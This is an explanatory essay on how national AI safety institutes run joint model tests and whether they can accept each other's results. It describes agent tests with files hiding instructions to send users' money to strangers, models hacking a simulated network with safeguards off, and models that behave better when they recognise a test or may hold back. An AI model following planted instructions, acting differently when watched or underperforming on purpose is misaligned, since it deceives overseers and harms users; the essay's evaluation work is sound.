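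The network completed its first agreed guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators on automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It does not cover tests of safeguards or of how often a model misbehaves, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of the detail on testing agents. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so it does not help a government decide how much weight to give another government's score. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will next work on further guidance, especially on agents.

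### Three joint exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on public sets of questions. On school maths problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore at first recorded 89.9 per cent of answers as correct, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4.

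The teams then compared their code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Their software also picked out the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, so its measured error rate fell from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent although the model had not changed.

A reading test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. This time the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts:

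| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The score is F1, or 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's. The scores differed by up to 9.4 points even though nobody had made a mistake. If a law had required a score of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States.

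The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that native speakers could help design fairer tests.

The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has detailed findings for nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes used one language model as a grader and examined how well it graded.

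The same nine members ran the third exercise, on AI agents, and published results in July 2025. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, appears in neither list of participants. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two models the tasks in English and eight other languages. Two more models graded the agents' work, and people checked the grades.

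The grading rules could easily have been different. In some tasks, a user asks for something harmless, but a file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passes if it ignores the instruction and does the harmless job, but fails if it refuses the whole job, even though no money has moved. An institute interested only in theft might have counted that refusal as a pass.

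Tools raised a similar problem. In some existing tests, a language model simulates the agent's tools, and its replies can vary from run to run. The institutes wrote fixed tools by hand instead, which made the test less realistic but gave agents the same responses in every language.

According to the European Commission, Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them. The report analyses the effects of changed prompts and of bugs in the simulated computers. Seah and colleagues say the exercise was mainly about learning how to test agents, so its scores are a poor basis for judging the models.

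South Korea and Singapore, which already accept each other's security labels for smart devices, have since run a smaller joint exercise. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the exercise, which tested whether agents can finish common multi-step tasks without leaking sensitive data.

### What two institutes must match

These exercises and the network's guidance suggest six conditions that two institutes should match, or at least record, before they exchange results:

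| Condition | How a difference can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | An update can change the model's abilities. Two companies can also run the same model with different settings, such as how much text it can take in. |
| Safeguards | A model that refuses to attack a network may look unable to do so. |
| Tools | A model with internet access may look up the answers. |
| Time and computing budget | A model may fail in an hour and succeed in a day. |
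| Scoring | Graders may disagree, or count several attempts differently. |
| Access | An institute with only the public version cannot switch off the safeguards. |

The number of attempts can greatly change the reported score. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts. An institute that reports the average would correctly report 30 per cent, while one that counts a task as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds would correctly report 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

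NAAIMES wants evaluators to grade answers consistently, but allows different prompts for different models when the goal is to find out the most that each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. A team checking another institute's work should first use the same prompts and then vary them.

Even a perfectly matched test may not answer a government's question. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that a test should reflect where and how people will use the system. A British test of a model would be weak evidence about a Kenyan health service's chatbot built on it, if the chatbot has its own instructions, patient records and users who write in Kiswahili.

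### Britain's Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a good example of a result that other countries might want to use. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examines three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with fairly strong defences. The institute spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier tests, did not plant a weakness for the models to find. Each model had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, without a login or human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

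| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An institute that stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes as failures, because those runs took 42.6 hours or longer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

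The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the institute turned off some Windows security features because they worked badly with the simulation, and that the computers' security updates dated from before September. The network also had no cloud systems or real users.

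The institute also misconfigured a router. The error let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Japan's institute could reasonably conclude from this report that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, can take over a fairly well-defended network once it has some access. The institute would need other evidence to conclude that a customer in Tokyo could do the same with the public product, or that the model would get past a bank's security team.

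Repeating the test does not solve the router problem, because every run had the same extra access. Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest that the true success rate with that access is at least about 74 per cent on this network. The institute disclosed the mistake and plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately. Another government can allow for an error it knows about, so undiscovered errors are the greater danger in accepting someone else's result.

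### Updates and models that recognise a test

Test results also go out of date. The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI then launched it with tighter safeguards, so the public was already using a different version when the institute published its results on 1 December.

An updated model may also be more capable. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of an Anthropic model completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

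A Common Criteria certificate normally lasts five years, but an AI test result should probably lapse whenever the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards in a way that could affect the result. Governments relying on it would need the developer to tell them about such changes.

The other difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. NAAIMES lists this among the common problems evaluators face. Some models write that they suspect a test, and evaluators can count those cases. But a model may also notice a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still looking for a way to measure how often this happens.

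Suppose a model leaks private data in 4 per cent of ordinary tasks but only 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of one institute's tasks, that institute will measure a leak rate of 2.5 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent of a second institute's tasks, that institute will measure 1.3 per cent. The first measurement would be almost twice the second, and both would be below the real rate of 4 per cent.

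Using the same test everywhere makes results easier to compare, but sharing the questions widely among institutes could make them more likely to end up in the data that developers use to train new models. Keeping some of the questions private reduces that risk but makes the results harder for others to check.

Both difficulties affect reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that fails a hacking test may have held back, or may succeed after an update. A model that succeeds can do the task under those conditions, unless it cheated or the test was faulty. Governments therefore have more reason to act on each other's warnings than to accept each other's assurances that a model is safe.

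### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026. Britain hopes to conclude it in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
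- **Openness:** developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The announcement does not specify whether the independent experts would be government institutes or auditors the developers hire, or whether one country would have to accept another's checks. According to the announcement, the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, so Britain could end up testing models for several governments. That would be simpler than mutual recognition, but Britain's mistakes would affect more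 countries.

The G20 would bring in countries outside the testing network, including China, India and Brazil, but it may be hard to persuade all its members to support more oversight. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that in September the group backed the Carolina Principles, part of a US push to avoid new AI regulators. China and Russia were among the supporters, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Independent checks do not strictly require a new regulator, but they do require an authority that can demand access to the models.

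### Sharing a test or repeating it

Few people can build a test like Zero Energy, and ten institutes would waste much of their time if each built its own version. Some members have fewer resources than others, and IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests joint funding to help them take part. If institutes share results, fewer of them also need access to an unreleased model without safeguards, so there are fewer places where someone could steal it.

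The first joint exercise is the best argument for repeating tests. If Singapore had been the only tester, its score of 89.9 per cent might have gone unchallenged. As with audits, repetition is most valuable when the second team works independently, for example by building its own test.

Secrecy gives governments another reason to test for themselves. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, proposes principles for reporting results so that others can compare them. It recommends openness except for sensitive material, such as test data on cyberattacks or biological weapons. A foreign government would then have to trust a summary of the tests it most wanted to check. Institutes with close ties to intelligence agencies may also be unwilling to reveal which weaknesses they know how to exploit.

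A second institute could get much of the benefit of a full repeat at a lower cost by inspecting the network before the test, reading the transcripts, and repeating a few runs with different prompts and time limits. Someone checking the router might have found the extra access before the models used it. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price cost about $2,000 in model use, a small expense compared with five months of building and securing the network. If a test is too secret to share in full, allied governments could let each other's staff inspect it on site.
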